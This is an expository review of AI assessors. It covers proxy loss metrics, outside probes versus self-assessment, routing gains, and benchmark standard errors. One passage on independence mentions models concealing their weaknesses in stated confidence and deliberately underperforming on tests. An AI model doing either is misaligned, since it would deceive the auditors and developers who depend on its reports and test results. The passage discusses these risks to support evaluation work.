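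The same property simplifies the regression results. An assessor trained on unsigned logistic errors has the same ρ whether the target is absolute, squared or logistic error, so each dataset has only three correlations to compare, one for each unsigned training metric. Logistic error tends to give the best ranking, followed by absolute error and then squared error. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues remark that the results seem to be transitive, which is because there are only three correlations to put in order. The experiment also doesn't test the conversion formulas for these pairs, because any other increasing formula would have produced the same results.

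### How large are the gains?

A net score counts wins but not their size, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also averaged the differences in ρ, treating non-significant differences as zero. The spherical score had a net score of −4 as a proxy for the quadratic score, but the average difference was only 0.006. They note that the logistic error's margins are also smaller than its net scores suggest.

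Very small differences can be statistically significant here because some of the datasets are so large. The largest has 500,000 instances, and 30% of 30% of them, or 45,000, are left for testing the assessor. With 255 subject systems, that gives up to 11 million rows. At the other extreme, the dataset of 145 software projects leaves only about 13 projects for testing. If the bootstrap resampled rows rather than projects, it treated 255 results on the same project as independent evidence, which would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Two of the ten regression datasets also aren't fully independent, because they use the same recordings of Parkinson's patients to predict different clinical scores.

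### A converted average is not the average that the user wants

Standard regression methods minimise squared error, so they learn to predict the mean of whatever metric they train on. This causes a problem for the proxy route, because converting the mean of one metric may not give the mean of another. Suppose the energy model's absolute error for household A is 1 or 9 kilowatt-hours, with equal probability. The mean absolute error is 5, which gives 25 when squared, but the mean squared error is (1 + 81)/2 = 41. The difference of 16 is the variance of the absolute error, since the mean of the squares of any quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance.

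Household B always has an error of 6, so both assessors predict a squared error of 36. The target assessor correctly ranks A as the riskier household, 41 to 36, while the proxy assessor ranks B as riskier, 36 to 25. These predictions contain no sampling error, so a proxy assessor with unlimited data would still put the two households in the wrong order.

The logistic proxy widens the gap. With a mean absolute error of 5.5 across the two households, errors of 1 and 9 have logistic values of about 0.10 and 0.72. Their average converts back to an error of 4.3 and a squared error of about 19, less than half the true figure. The more strongly a proxy compresses large errors, the more it understates the expected squared error of instances whose errors vary.

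The bias can go the other way in classification. If the subject gives the correct class a probability of either 0.9 or 0.3, its average quadratic score is 0.50. Averaging the logarithmic scores and converting the result to a quadratic score gives 0.54.

Sometimes the bias doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the errors for every household follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and only the spread differs. The mean absolute error is then 0.80 times the standard deviation, and its square is 0.64 times the mean squared error. The converted predictions are all 36% too low but in the right order, and multiplying them by 1.57 would correct them. Since ρ depends only on the order of the predictions, the correction wouldn't change it. A user who wants to exclude every household with an expected squared error above 30 needs the correction, but one who wants to exclude the worst tenth of households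 doesn't.

This bias does not arise if the user wants a median or another quantile. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) notes that applying any increasing conversion to a quantile gives the same quantile of the converted values. The five identical-looking households from the previous section had errors of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14. Their median error is 2, and their median squared error is 2 squared, or 4. Their mean error is 4, but their mean squared error is 41.2 rather than 16. A builder could therefore predict the median or 90th percentile of any convenient proxy and safely convert it to the user's metric. This helps only if the user needs a quantile, and the median would hide the household with an error of 14.

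### Why signed proxies fail

If the energy model is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a household's consumption by 5, the mean signed error is 0, and an assessor trained on signed errors will learn to predict 0. The absolute value of that prediction is also 0, but the actual absolute error is always 5. The training data contain the size of every error, but averaging the signed values loses this information because the positive and negative errors cancel.

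This matches what Romero-Alvarado and colleagues saw. In their plots for one of the Parkinson's datasets, assessors trained on signed errors made predictions close to zero and underestimated large losses, whichever of the five algorithms the subject system used. It would be surprising if they had done much better. If an assessor could predict from a household's features that the estimate would be 5 too high, the owner could improve the energy model by subtracting 5. Training a subject system tends to remove errors of that kind, which leaves mostly the size of the error to predict, and in most of the regression datasets the residuals were centred on zero.

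### Learning from heavy-tailed data

With unlimited data, training an assessor on a proxy could not beat training it directly on the target metric at predicting that metric's mean. If a proxy does give better predictions, it must be because the assessor learns more from limited data that way. Statisticians were studying this possibility long before AI assessors existed, because they often need to estimate how the spread of a measurement varies with its circumstances.

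In *Variance Function Estimation*, Davidian and Carroll (1986) compared methods that learn the spread from squared residuals, absolute residuals or the logarithms of absolute residuals. They measured each method's large-sample efficiency relative to squared residuals. An efficiency of 2 means that squared residuals need twice as much data for the same precision. In their examples, most errors come from a normal distribution, and a small fraction come from one with three times the standard deviation.

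| Share of errors from the wider distribution | Absolute residuals | Logarithms of residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 0.2% | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 2.04 | 1.22 |

Squared residuals are best when the errors are exactly normal, but two unusual observations in a thousand are enough to cancel the advantage. Davidian and Carroll found that outliers harm estimates of the spread much more than estimates of an average. *Robust estimation of heteroscedastic regression models* (2023) reports simulations in which outliers pushed least-squares estimates of the spread above the true values, while robust estimates stayed close to them.

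The logarithm does worst with normal errors because it is oversensitive to small errors rather than large ones. When a subject's estimate is almost exactly right, the logarithm of the error is a huge negative number, and one such case can distort the whole fit. Davidian and Carroll recommend removing the smallest few residuals before using this method. The logistic error avoids both problems because it levels off for large errors and is nearly proportional to the error for small ones, which may be partly why it did well.

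These calculations assume that errors have the same symmetric shape everywhere and differ only in scale. A proxy also ranks instances correctly under that assumption, but households A and B violate it. Using a proxy adds some bias but reduces noise. This trade-off is most attractive when data are scarce, errors have heavy tails, and the shape of the errors varies little between instances.

### Do large errors count twice?

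Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that training an assessor directly on squared errors penalises large residuals twice. The residual is squared once to produce the number the assessor must predict. Training then squares the difference between that number and the assessor's prediction, so the largest residuals enter the training loss at roughly the fourth power. If the largest error among the five households had been 20 instead of 14, the mean squared error would have nearly doubled, from 41.2 to 82, and the mean absolute error would have risen from 4 to 5.2. The mean logistic error, with B held fixed, would have risen only from 0.353 to 0.360.

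Whether to ignore this difference depends on what causes the large errors. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues assume that most of them are chance events that no assessor could foresee, in which case an assessor loses little by discounting them. But the features of some instances may signal a small chance of a disastrous error, as fog does for a self-driving car. A user concerned with safety would want those instances at the top of the list.

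The explanation is also harder to apply to classification, where the best proxy was the logarithmic score, which exaggerates the worst cases instead of compressing them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that the other scores may penalise bad forecasts too little. That is possible, but it explains the classification results by the opposite effect from the one used to explain the other half of the results.

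Another explanation would cover both halves. Rank correlation gives every instance's position equal weight, and the subject handles most instances well. Suppose a subject assigns the correct class probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 on three instances. The quadratic scores are 0.98, 0.995 and 0.9998, which are almost identical on a scale from −1 to 1. The spherical scores are even closer, at 0.994, 0.999 and 1.000. The logarithmic scores are −0.11, −0.05 and −0.01, so training on them penalises an assessor more for missing the differences. The logarithmic score spreads out these easy cases the most and the spherical score the least, which matches the order of their performance as proxies.

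The same is true in regression. Squaring compresses small errors toward zero, while the logistic error spreads them over most of its range. The main exception in classification also fits. On the Higgs dataset of particle collisions, the logarithmic score was a poor proxy for the quadratic score, and the subjects' probabilities for the correct class clustered around 0.5 instead of near 1. A simple test would be to train an assessor directly on the rank of each loss. If spreading out the typical cases is what helps, this assessor should do at least as well as the logistic and logarithmic proxies.

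### A better ranking can be a worse answer

Rank correlation can also favour a proxy even when the target assessor is perfect. Suppose the energy model's error for household C is 1 nine times out of ten and 20 the other time, while its error for household D is always 3. The mean squared error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 400 = 40.9 for C and 9 for D, so a perfect target assessor predicts a much higher loss for C than for D. But on any given day, C has a 90% chance of the smaller error. In a test set with equal numbers of households like C and D, the assessor's predictions would have a negative rank correlation with the actual losses.

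An assessor trained on absolute errors would predict 2.9 for C and 3 for D, putting them in the opposite order. Its rank correlation would be positive, and the study's scoring would count this as a win for the proxy. But if the harm to the owner is proportional to the squared error, following the proxy would be a serious mistake.

Gneiting describes a similar reversal in a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts. The quantity to predict was the square of a normally distributed variable, like the squared error of a model with normal residuals. One forecaster knew and reported the true mean each day, while another always forecast 0.05. The second forecaster had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a much higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07). Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should tell forecasters in advance either how it will score them or which feature of the distribution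 to report.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have shown that some proxies produce better rankings of actual losses on this kind of data, but not whether those proxies predict expected squared error better. Testing this would require scoring the converted predictions in the target's own units, for example by mean squared error. Tešić and colleagues list mean squared error and the related R² as ways to evaluate assessors of continuous scores. Both measures would penalise predictions that are 36% too low, though they would also be sensitive to a few extreme losses.

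### Predicting the distribution

Under the definition that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced, an assessor estimates the probability of every possible score, which avoids the choice between target and proxy. If an assessor returned "1 or 9, with equal probability" for household A, the owner could calculate the mean absolute error of 5, the mean squared error of 41, or the 50% chance of an error above 8. Users who weigh errors differently could also share one assessor. Gneiting likewise argues that forecasts should ideally be distributions.

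Predicting a distribution removes the bias from converting an average, but a distribution is harder to learn. The builder might have the assessor predict several quantiles, or choose a standard shape and have the assessor predict its centre and spread. Either approach can be inaccurate in the tail, where data are scarcest and squared error is most sensitive. To estimate how often C's error reaches 20, for example, an assessor must be trained on enough households like C for the rare large errors to appear in the data.

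A builder can also check the levels directly by setting aside some instances, converting the proxy's predictions for them, and fitting a correction from the converted predictions to the actual target values. With the normally distributed errors described earlier, the correction would multiply the converted predictions by about 1.57. The correction cannot fix a wrong ordering, such as the proxy's ordering of A and B, unless it also uses features that reveal how much the errors vary.

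For metrics made up of several parts, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest predicting each part with a separate assessor and combining the results. This is exact when the metric is a weighted sum, such as a toxicity score that is 60% insults and 40% threats, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. It can fail for other combinations. F1, a common measure for search and detection systems, combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall R (the share of correct items that the system flags) as 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a system is equally likely to have P = 1 and R = 0.2 or P = 0.2 and R = 1 on a batch of documents. F1 is 0.33 in both cases, but mean precision and mean recall are both 0.6, and combining them gives an F1 of 0.6. The assessors would also need to predict how precision and recall vary together.

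### Do the results apply to language models?

Many assessors for language models, including those in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, predict only whether an answer will be right. This removes the conversion bias, because the probability of success determines the whole distribution of scores. For example, squaring a score of 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged. The bias returns when assessors predict partial marks, running costs, completion times or degrees of toxicity.

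Researchers who forecast language models' performance from training compute face a similar choice. They can predict benchmark accuracy directly, or predict a smoother quantity, such as the model's loss on text, and convert it to accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) argue for predicting accuracy directly in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted a simple curve relating accuracy to compute on smaller training runs, then used it to forecast runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points. They found that the direct method extrapolated better than two-stage methods, in which errors from both stages accumulate.

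The shape of the conversion can make this worse. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), the proxy is the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, and an S-shaped curve converts it to accuracy. The model being forecast was near the steepest part of the curve, where a small error in the proxy becomes a large error in accuracy. The logistic error has the same problem near 1, where a difference of 0.01 changed the predicted squared error from 280 to 371.

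Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found the opposite. They measured how well models predicted each next fragment of experts' worked solutions to difficult problems. From these measurements they built 80 proxies, using statistics such as how often the expert's next fragment was among the model's top guesses. They ranked 18 models on benchmarks they had not used to choose the proxies. A combination of proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute, their proxy had roughly half the error of the alternatives.

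These findings can be reconciled because they concern different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, where accuracy already gave a clear signal. Patel and colleagues focused on hard problems on which weak models all score about the same, so accuracy gives a forecaster almost nothing to fit. A proxy is most useful when the target metric hardly varies in the available data. Patel and colleagues' proxies also draw on new measurements of the models, whereas the logistic error only re-expresses a residual that the builder already has.

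Both groups forecast a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark, not its score on a single instance, so their results are only indirect evidence about assessors. As of late 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the 2025 experiment or extended it to language models. The residuals of tree-based models on tabular data may have quite different tails from, say, the cost overruns of an AI agent that sometimes gets stuck in a loop. For an agent like that, most of the expected cost could come from the rare runs that the logistic error is designed to down-weight.

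## Can an outside assessor predict a system better than the system itself can?

Before a language model answers a question, it may already contain signs of whether it will succeed, such as whether it has stored the relevant fact. An outside assessor may not be able to see those signs, but it can learn from a long record of successes and failures, including those of other systems. The table lists five kinds of information an assessor can use and the access and spending each requires.

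| Information | Access needed | Cost for each new system | Cost for each new instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the instance | The text, and graded answers from the subject | Hundreds or thousands of graded answers | Very small |
| Results of other systems | A shared table of results | None, but the forecasts treat the new system like the old ones | Very small |
| A few reference results | Permission to query the subject | About 100 graded answers | Very small |
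| Stated confidence | Permission to query the subject | None, or some graded answers to correct its calibration | One short reply from the subject |
| Internal activations | The subject's weights, or its developer's help | Hundreds or thousands of graded answers | The subject reads the question but writes nothing |

### Early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues tested two kinds of self-prediction. For P(True), a model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained the model to estimate its chance of success before proposing any answer. The P(IK) forecasts partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. They rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint for a maths problem, both of which make success more likely.

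Training an assessor for a single system takes many graded answers, and developers often release new versions. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo tried to avoid most of this grading by training one assessor on the results of many language models. They described each model only by which of about 100 reference questions it had answered correctly. To get forecasts for a new model, a user runs it on those questions and gives the assessor the graded results.

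This assessor was trained on older OpenAI models and tested on four versions of GPT-4, using a collection of 22 reasoning datasets. It predicted nearly as well as assessors that had each used about 26,000 graded answers from the model being tested, as long as the new questions came from the same mix of datasets. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. Forecasts were generally worse on datasets absent from training, even from the assessors that had more than 200 times as much data on the model being tested.

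### Does a model have information that outsiders lack?

Researchers can compare an outside assessor with the system itself by training both on the same record of the system's successes and failures. If the system has useful private information, it should predict its own results better than the assessor can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2025) reports this comparison for Llama3-70B, with Qwen2.5-72B as the assessor, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects. Without seeing any answers, Llama correctly predicted whether it would succeed 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted Llama's success or failure 78.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would do just as well.

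When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' work better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. They also trained a much smaller model on the combined results of eight models, and it outperformed predictors trained on each model's results separately. The predictor could see the answer in most of these tests, but training on the combined results still added about 2 percentage points of accuracy when it could not.

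*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing inside and outside predictors can hide a model's private information about whether it will succeed. The study used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, to predict the success of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Inside probes read the activations of the model being predicted, and outside probes read another model's. Over the full test sets, the best outside probes were usually as good as the inside ones. But pairs of models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a sign that one model would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too.

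They therefore looked only at questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. In this subset, inside probes did better than outside probes on factual questions for all three models, but not on maths. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. It was absent in the models' early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a particular fact. The difficulty of a maths problem seems to depend more on the problem itself, which any capable model can read.

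Testing only on questions that exactly one model gets right handicaps the outside probe. Evidence in Llama's activations that Llama will succeed normally suggests that Qwen will too, but on these questions it suggests that Qwen will fail. The measured gap therefore probably overstates how much inside access helps on ordinary questions. Still, only these questions matter to a router choosing between the two models for accuracy, because either choice gives the same result on all the others.

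The evidence on other kinds of self-prediction is also mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models with about 8 billion parameters learned to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself, although some earlier experiments had found one.

### Reading success from activations

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to predict whether models would solve maths and programming problems. After the model reads a problem but before it writes anything, the probe takes the activations at one layer, computes a weighted sum using learned weights, and converts it into a probability of success. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84 over three maths datasets, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words in the problem. On programming problems, the probes' AUROC ranged from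 0.91 for a small coding model to about 0.7 for the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

The probe's forecasts became less accurate when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. Its average AUROC on maths fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one. Most of that fall comes from AIME, a hard competition with 30 test problems, of which the model failed only two at the high setting. The AUROC stayed at about 0.85 on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a larger set of competition problems, but fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on nearly 3,000 problems from the AMC, a contest for school students, so the decline is probably real. When a model reasons at length, more of its success may depend on what happens after the probe has made its forecast.

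The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did, and difficulty for the model differed more from difficulty for students as the model reasoned for longer. The model also wrote more on problems that students find hard, even those it could solve reliably, so a long chain of reasoning is a poor sign of likely failure.

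A probe works for only one model, and it can lose accuracy on new material. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting, a probe trained on school word problems had an AUROC of 0.66 on MATH, compared with 0.86 for one trained on MATH.

### Asking the system

A system can be asked how confident it is without access to its activations. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked gpt-oss-120b for its chance of solving each of 423 competition maths problems in one attempt. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.859. When Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B estimated gpt-oss-120b's chances on the same problems, their forecasts had AUROCs of 0.743 and 0.768. The self-assessment used an average of 340 tokens (fragments of text) per problem, compared with about 18,200 for an attempt.

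Only 329 of the self-assessments were usable, while the other two models gave an estimate for every problem. This probably explains little of the gap, because the benchmark's own difficulty ratings predicted success about equally well on both sets (0.773 and 0.756). More seriously, neither outside model had trained on gpt-oss-120b's results, so both had to guess at its abilities. They may also be worse at judging hard maths. The experiment shows that self-assessment can beat an untrained outsider, but an assessor trained on the subject's results might have done much better.

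Self-assessment also worked better in some subjects than in others. When gpt-oss-120b judged answers it had already given, its AUROC was 0.88 on the maths problems but only about 0.6 on biology questions. An operator would need graded biology answers to discover this weakness.

### Independence or inside information?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues value assessors that are separate from the system being assessed, partly because an auditor can build one for data that the developer never used. A system's stated confidence comes from the same system whose reliability is in doubt. A developer could train a model to state high confidence, and a model that had learned to conceal its weaknesses could also conceal them when reporting its confidence. An activation probe is harder to mislead because it learns from graded results, but the developer of a closed model decides who can see the activations.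 An assessor trained on many systems also lets a buyer compare them by the same method.

Supporters of self-assessment can reply that an auditor can correct a system's stated confidence by checking it against graded answers. The correction is reliable only for the kinds of instance the auditor tests, and it fails if the system behaves differently during tests. But an outside assessor also learns from test results, so a system that deliberately underperformed on tests would mislead both the auditor and the assessor.

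The argument for using inside information is that it can be more accurate and can adapt to one system. An outside assessor trained mostly on older models may miss what is new about the latest one, such as extra training in law. The model's stated confidence might reflect that training immediately, while the assessor would need new reference results that include legal questions. Probes have less of this advantage, because an update changes the model's activations and the builder may have to retrain the probe.

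Ashuach and colleagues' results weaken the argument from accuracy. They suggest that an auditor who can't see a closed model's activations could run each question through an open model instead, and train a probe on the open model's activations and the closed model's graded answers. This should lose little accuracy on average, though Ashuach and colleagues tested it only on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. If a developer grants access, an auditor can independently train a probe on the closed model's own activations, without relying on the developer's own forecasts.

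### When routing can benefit from an assessor

Accurate forecasts help a router only if they change its choices. If pᵢ(x) is system i's chance of success on instance x, perfect knowledge of these chances raises accuracy by

gain = average over x of [maxᵢ pᵢ(x)] − maxᵢ [average over x of pᵢ(x)]

On equal numbers of easy and hard instances, systems P and Q from the opening example each average 50%. Sending easy instances to P and hard ones to Q gives (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%, a gain of 20 points. Suppose system T, which solves 95% of easy instances and 30% of hard ones, replaces Q. T is better than P on both kinds, so the router should always choose T, and routing gains nothing over using T alone. The same forecasts could still help an operator who can decline hard instances.

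Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, looked for this kind of gain among 66 language models on four benchmarks. Their basic router predicted each model's score from the question's text and chose the model with the highest predicted score. The table compares this router with always using the model that did best on the training questions.

| Benchmark | Score of best single model | Share of models tied for best on a typical question | Change in score from routing |
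|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | 0.722 | 36% | +0.016 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.803 | 55% | −0.024 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.903 | 76% | −0.013 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.951 | 88% | −0.014 |

On a typical IFEval question, 88% of the models share the top score, and the best single model is usually one of them. A router can therefore gain almost nothing by switching, and it can lose by picking one of the few models that fail. Even the improvement on Omni-MATH was not statistically significant after Lu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

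Besides ties, an assessor is limited by luck it cannot foresee. An oracle that picked the best model for each question after seeing the results would score 0.996 on GPQA and 0.922 on Omni-MATH. Both benchmarks therefore seem to leave about 0.2 to gain, but some of that is luck. If two systems each succeed on a random half of all instances, independently of each other, the oracle scores 75%, while a router choosing in advance can expect only 50%. With 66 models answering multiple-choice questions, at least one will often be right by guessing.

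When models tie on accuracy, a router can still save money by choosing the cheapest. On MATH, a router built by Lugoloobi and colleagues from their probes matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's high setting at about 30% of the cost. But using the medium setting for every problem would have scored 91.4% and cost slightly less than the router. On the school word problems, the router scored 94.5% for $0.47, and a single small maths model scored the same for $0.43.

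Yang and colleagues studied a similar choice, in which the model stays the same but the amount of work varies. A single attempt solved 56.3% of their held-out problems. Repeated self-correction solved 78.5% using 47,600 tokens per problem, a team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer solved 84.9% using 401,900, and a larger group deliberation solved 88.9% using 622,100. They tried a rule that made a single attempt if the model's stated confidence was at least 70% and used self-correction otherwise. It solved 78.0% using 45,000 tokens, which is slightly fewer problems and about 5% fewer tokens than always using self-correction.

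Low confidence also didn't show which of the more token-intensive methods a problem needed. Among problems with a stated confidence between 20% and 40%, the least token-intensive method that worked was a single attempt for 22%, self-correction for 40%, the team for 13% and group deliberation for 12%. No method worked for the rest. Yang and colleagues then asked the model to forecast its success under each method separately. The best policy based on those forecasts solved about as many problems as the simple confidence rule, but used 52,900 tokens per problem.

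## Does a score describe the benchmark, or tasks like those in it?

Lu and colleagues report that routing raised the score on olympiad maths problems by 0.016, a figure that could describe those particular problems or olympiad problems in general. It would change slightly if a team repeated the experiment on the same problems, because models' answers vary from run to run. It would vary more if the team wrote new problems, because the result also depends on which problems are chosen.

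In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define a separate estimand (the exact quantity an evaluation sets out to estimate) for each reading. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected score on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is its expected score on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

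A developer checking whether an update has made a system worse at a fixed suite of tests needs benchmark accuracy. A hospital choosing a system for next year's questions needs generalised accuracy, because those questions won't be the ones in the benchmark. The builder of an assessor also needs generalised accuracy, because the assessor forecasts results on instances the system has not attempted. Likewise, an assessor's AUROC on 5,761 reasoning problems is of interest mainly as a guide to how well it would predict results on other problems.

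### Two standard errors

Suppose a benchmark has n items and the evaluator runs the system k times on each. The system's chance of success on item i is pᵢ. The within-item variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and it measures how much the results vary when the system repeats the same item. The between-item variance is the variance of pᵢ from one item to another. The variance of the reported score is then

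Fixed benchmark: within-item variance / (nk)
Wider population: (between-item variance + within-item variance / k) / n

The standard error is the square root of the variance. In the first formula, chance affects only the nk answers. In the second, it also affects which n items are in the benchmark, and repeating those items doesn't reduce that part of the variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived the second formula by treating the items as random draws from an unseen "super-population".

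If a system has a 0.9 chance of solving each of half the items in a 200-item benchmark and a 0.5 chance of solving each of the rest, its expected score is 0.7. The within-item variance is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. The between-item variance is 0.2² = 0.04, because every item's chance is 0.2 away from the average. With five runs per item, the standard error is √(0.17/1,000) = 0.013 for the fixed benchmark and √((0.04 + 0.17/5)/200) = 0.019 for the population of similar tasks.

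| Runs per item | Standard error, fixed benchmark | Standard error, wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.014 |

More runs bring the first standard error towards zero, but the second never falls below √(0.04/200), or about 0.014. To reduce it further, the evaluator needs more items. If the same number of answers, 1,000, came from 1,000 items with one run each, the population standard error would be 0.0145 instead of 0.019.

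The within-item variance also limits how low an assessor's Brier score can go. Even a perfect assessor would average 0.17 on this benchmark, and one that always forecast 0.7 would average 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21. The between-item variance, 0.04, is therefore the most an assessor can gain by telling items apart.

### What repeated runs can buy

An evaluator with 1,000 answers might treat them as 1,000 independent items. That gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 0.0145, which is too large for the fixed benchmark and too small for the population of similar tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this mistake for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They ran each model five times per problem with each of two prompts. Treating all the answers as independent typically gave intervals about half as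 wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the same 99.

The mistake was larger than in the 200-item example because the models were more consistent. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so most of the variance was between problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the population interval by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most, compared with 56% in the 200-item example. These figures depend on a setting that kept the models' word choices fairly predictable, and repetition could help more at more random settings. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could separate only 3 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

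Two or three runs are still worthwhile, because an evaluator with only one run per item cannot separate the two variances and so cannot calculate the fixed-benchmark standard error. Beyond that, the best number of runs for the population estimate depends on costs:

k = √((within-item variance × cost of an item) / (between-item variance × cost of a run))

On the LeetCode problems, five runs would be best if a new, verified problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. In the 200-item example, it would need to cost only about six times as much.

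The population formula also assumes that items are drawn independently. Benchmarks often contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage, and a system that misreads the passage may fail them all. Miller's correction for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, come from only 12 code repositories. Thousands more tasks from those repositories would therefore reveal little about how a system performs on others. An estimate of accuracy on the benchmark itself needs no such correction, because a repeat would use the same passages and repositories.

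### Two systems can differ on the benchmark but not in general

We can compare the system in the 200-item example, X, with a system Y that has a 0.5 chance of success on the items X finds easy and a 0.8 chance on the others. X averages 0.70 and Y averages 0.65. With five runs per item, the fixed-benchmark standard error of the difference is 1.9 points. The 95% interval for X's lead is about 1 to 9 points, so X is better on this benchmark.

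For the population, the standard error depends on how much the difference between X and Y varies from item to item. X leads by 40 points on half the items and trails by 30 on the rest, which raises the standard error to 3.1 points. The interval now runs from about −1 to 11, so X's lead could be due to which items the benchmark happens to contain. If Y were 5 points worse than X on every item, the difference would not vary and the two standard errors would be equal. Miller recommends comparing systems question by question because difficulty that both systems share then cancels out.

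### The mixed model that NIST proposes

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, which is standard in other fields but which few AI evaluators use. The simplest version adds one assumption to the Rasch model, that the question difficulties are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an unknown standard deviation. This makes the difficulties random effects. Each system's ability is a fixed effect, meaning a separate number to estimate, and the model is called "mixed" because it has both kinds of effect. Software finds the abilities and the standard deviation that make the whole table of results most likely, averaging over each question's possible difficulties.

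The last step is to average each system's chance of success over the fitted distribution of difficulties. A system with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance of success on a question of average difficulty. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its generalised accuracy is only about 70%, because a question harder than average lowers its chance by more than a question easier by the same amount raises it.

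The choice between fixed and random effects determines which claims the results support. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models that answered yes/no questions about 200 research papers. Its statistical model has random effects for papers and fixed effects for questions, so the comparison extends to new papers but not to new questions.

Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the publication, compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. Its intervals were valid for generalised accuracy, but they were the widest. Averaging several runs per question gave narrower intervals, and the mixed model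 gave the narrowest, with similar estimates of accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the simplest method's intervals were much too wide because it treats differences between questions as noise. NIST also notes that some pairs of models, such as X and Y, may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

The mixed model's extra precision depends on extra assumptions. It assumes that question difficulties follow a normal curve, which they might not. The simplest version also assumes that the same questions are hard for every system, which is false for X and Y. An evaluator can relax that assumption by adding a random effect for each combination of system and question, and can use the fitted model to help check the assumptions. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, so a single distribution of difficulty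 may hide differences between subjects.

Leaving out a term can also give the wrong precision. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a linear version of the mixed model to compare six small language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. With a random effect for the subject only, the standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the standard error from a direct question-by-question comparison.

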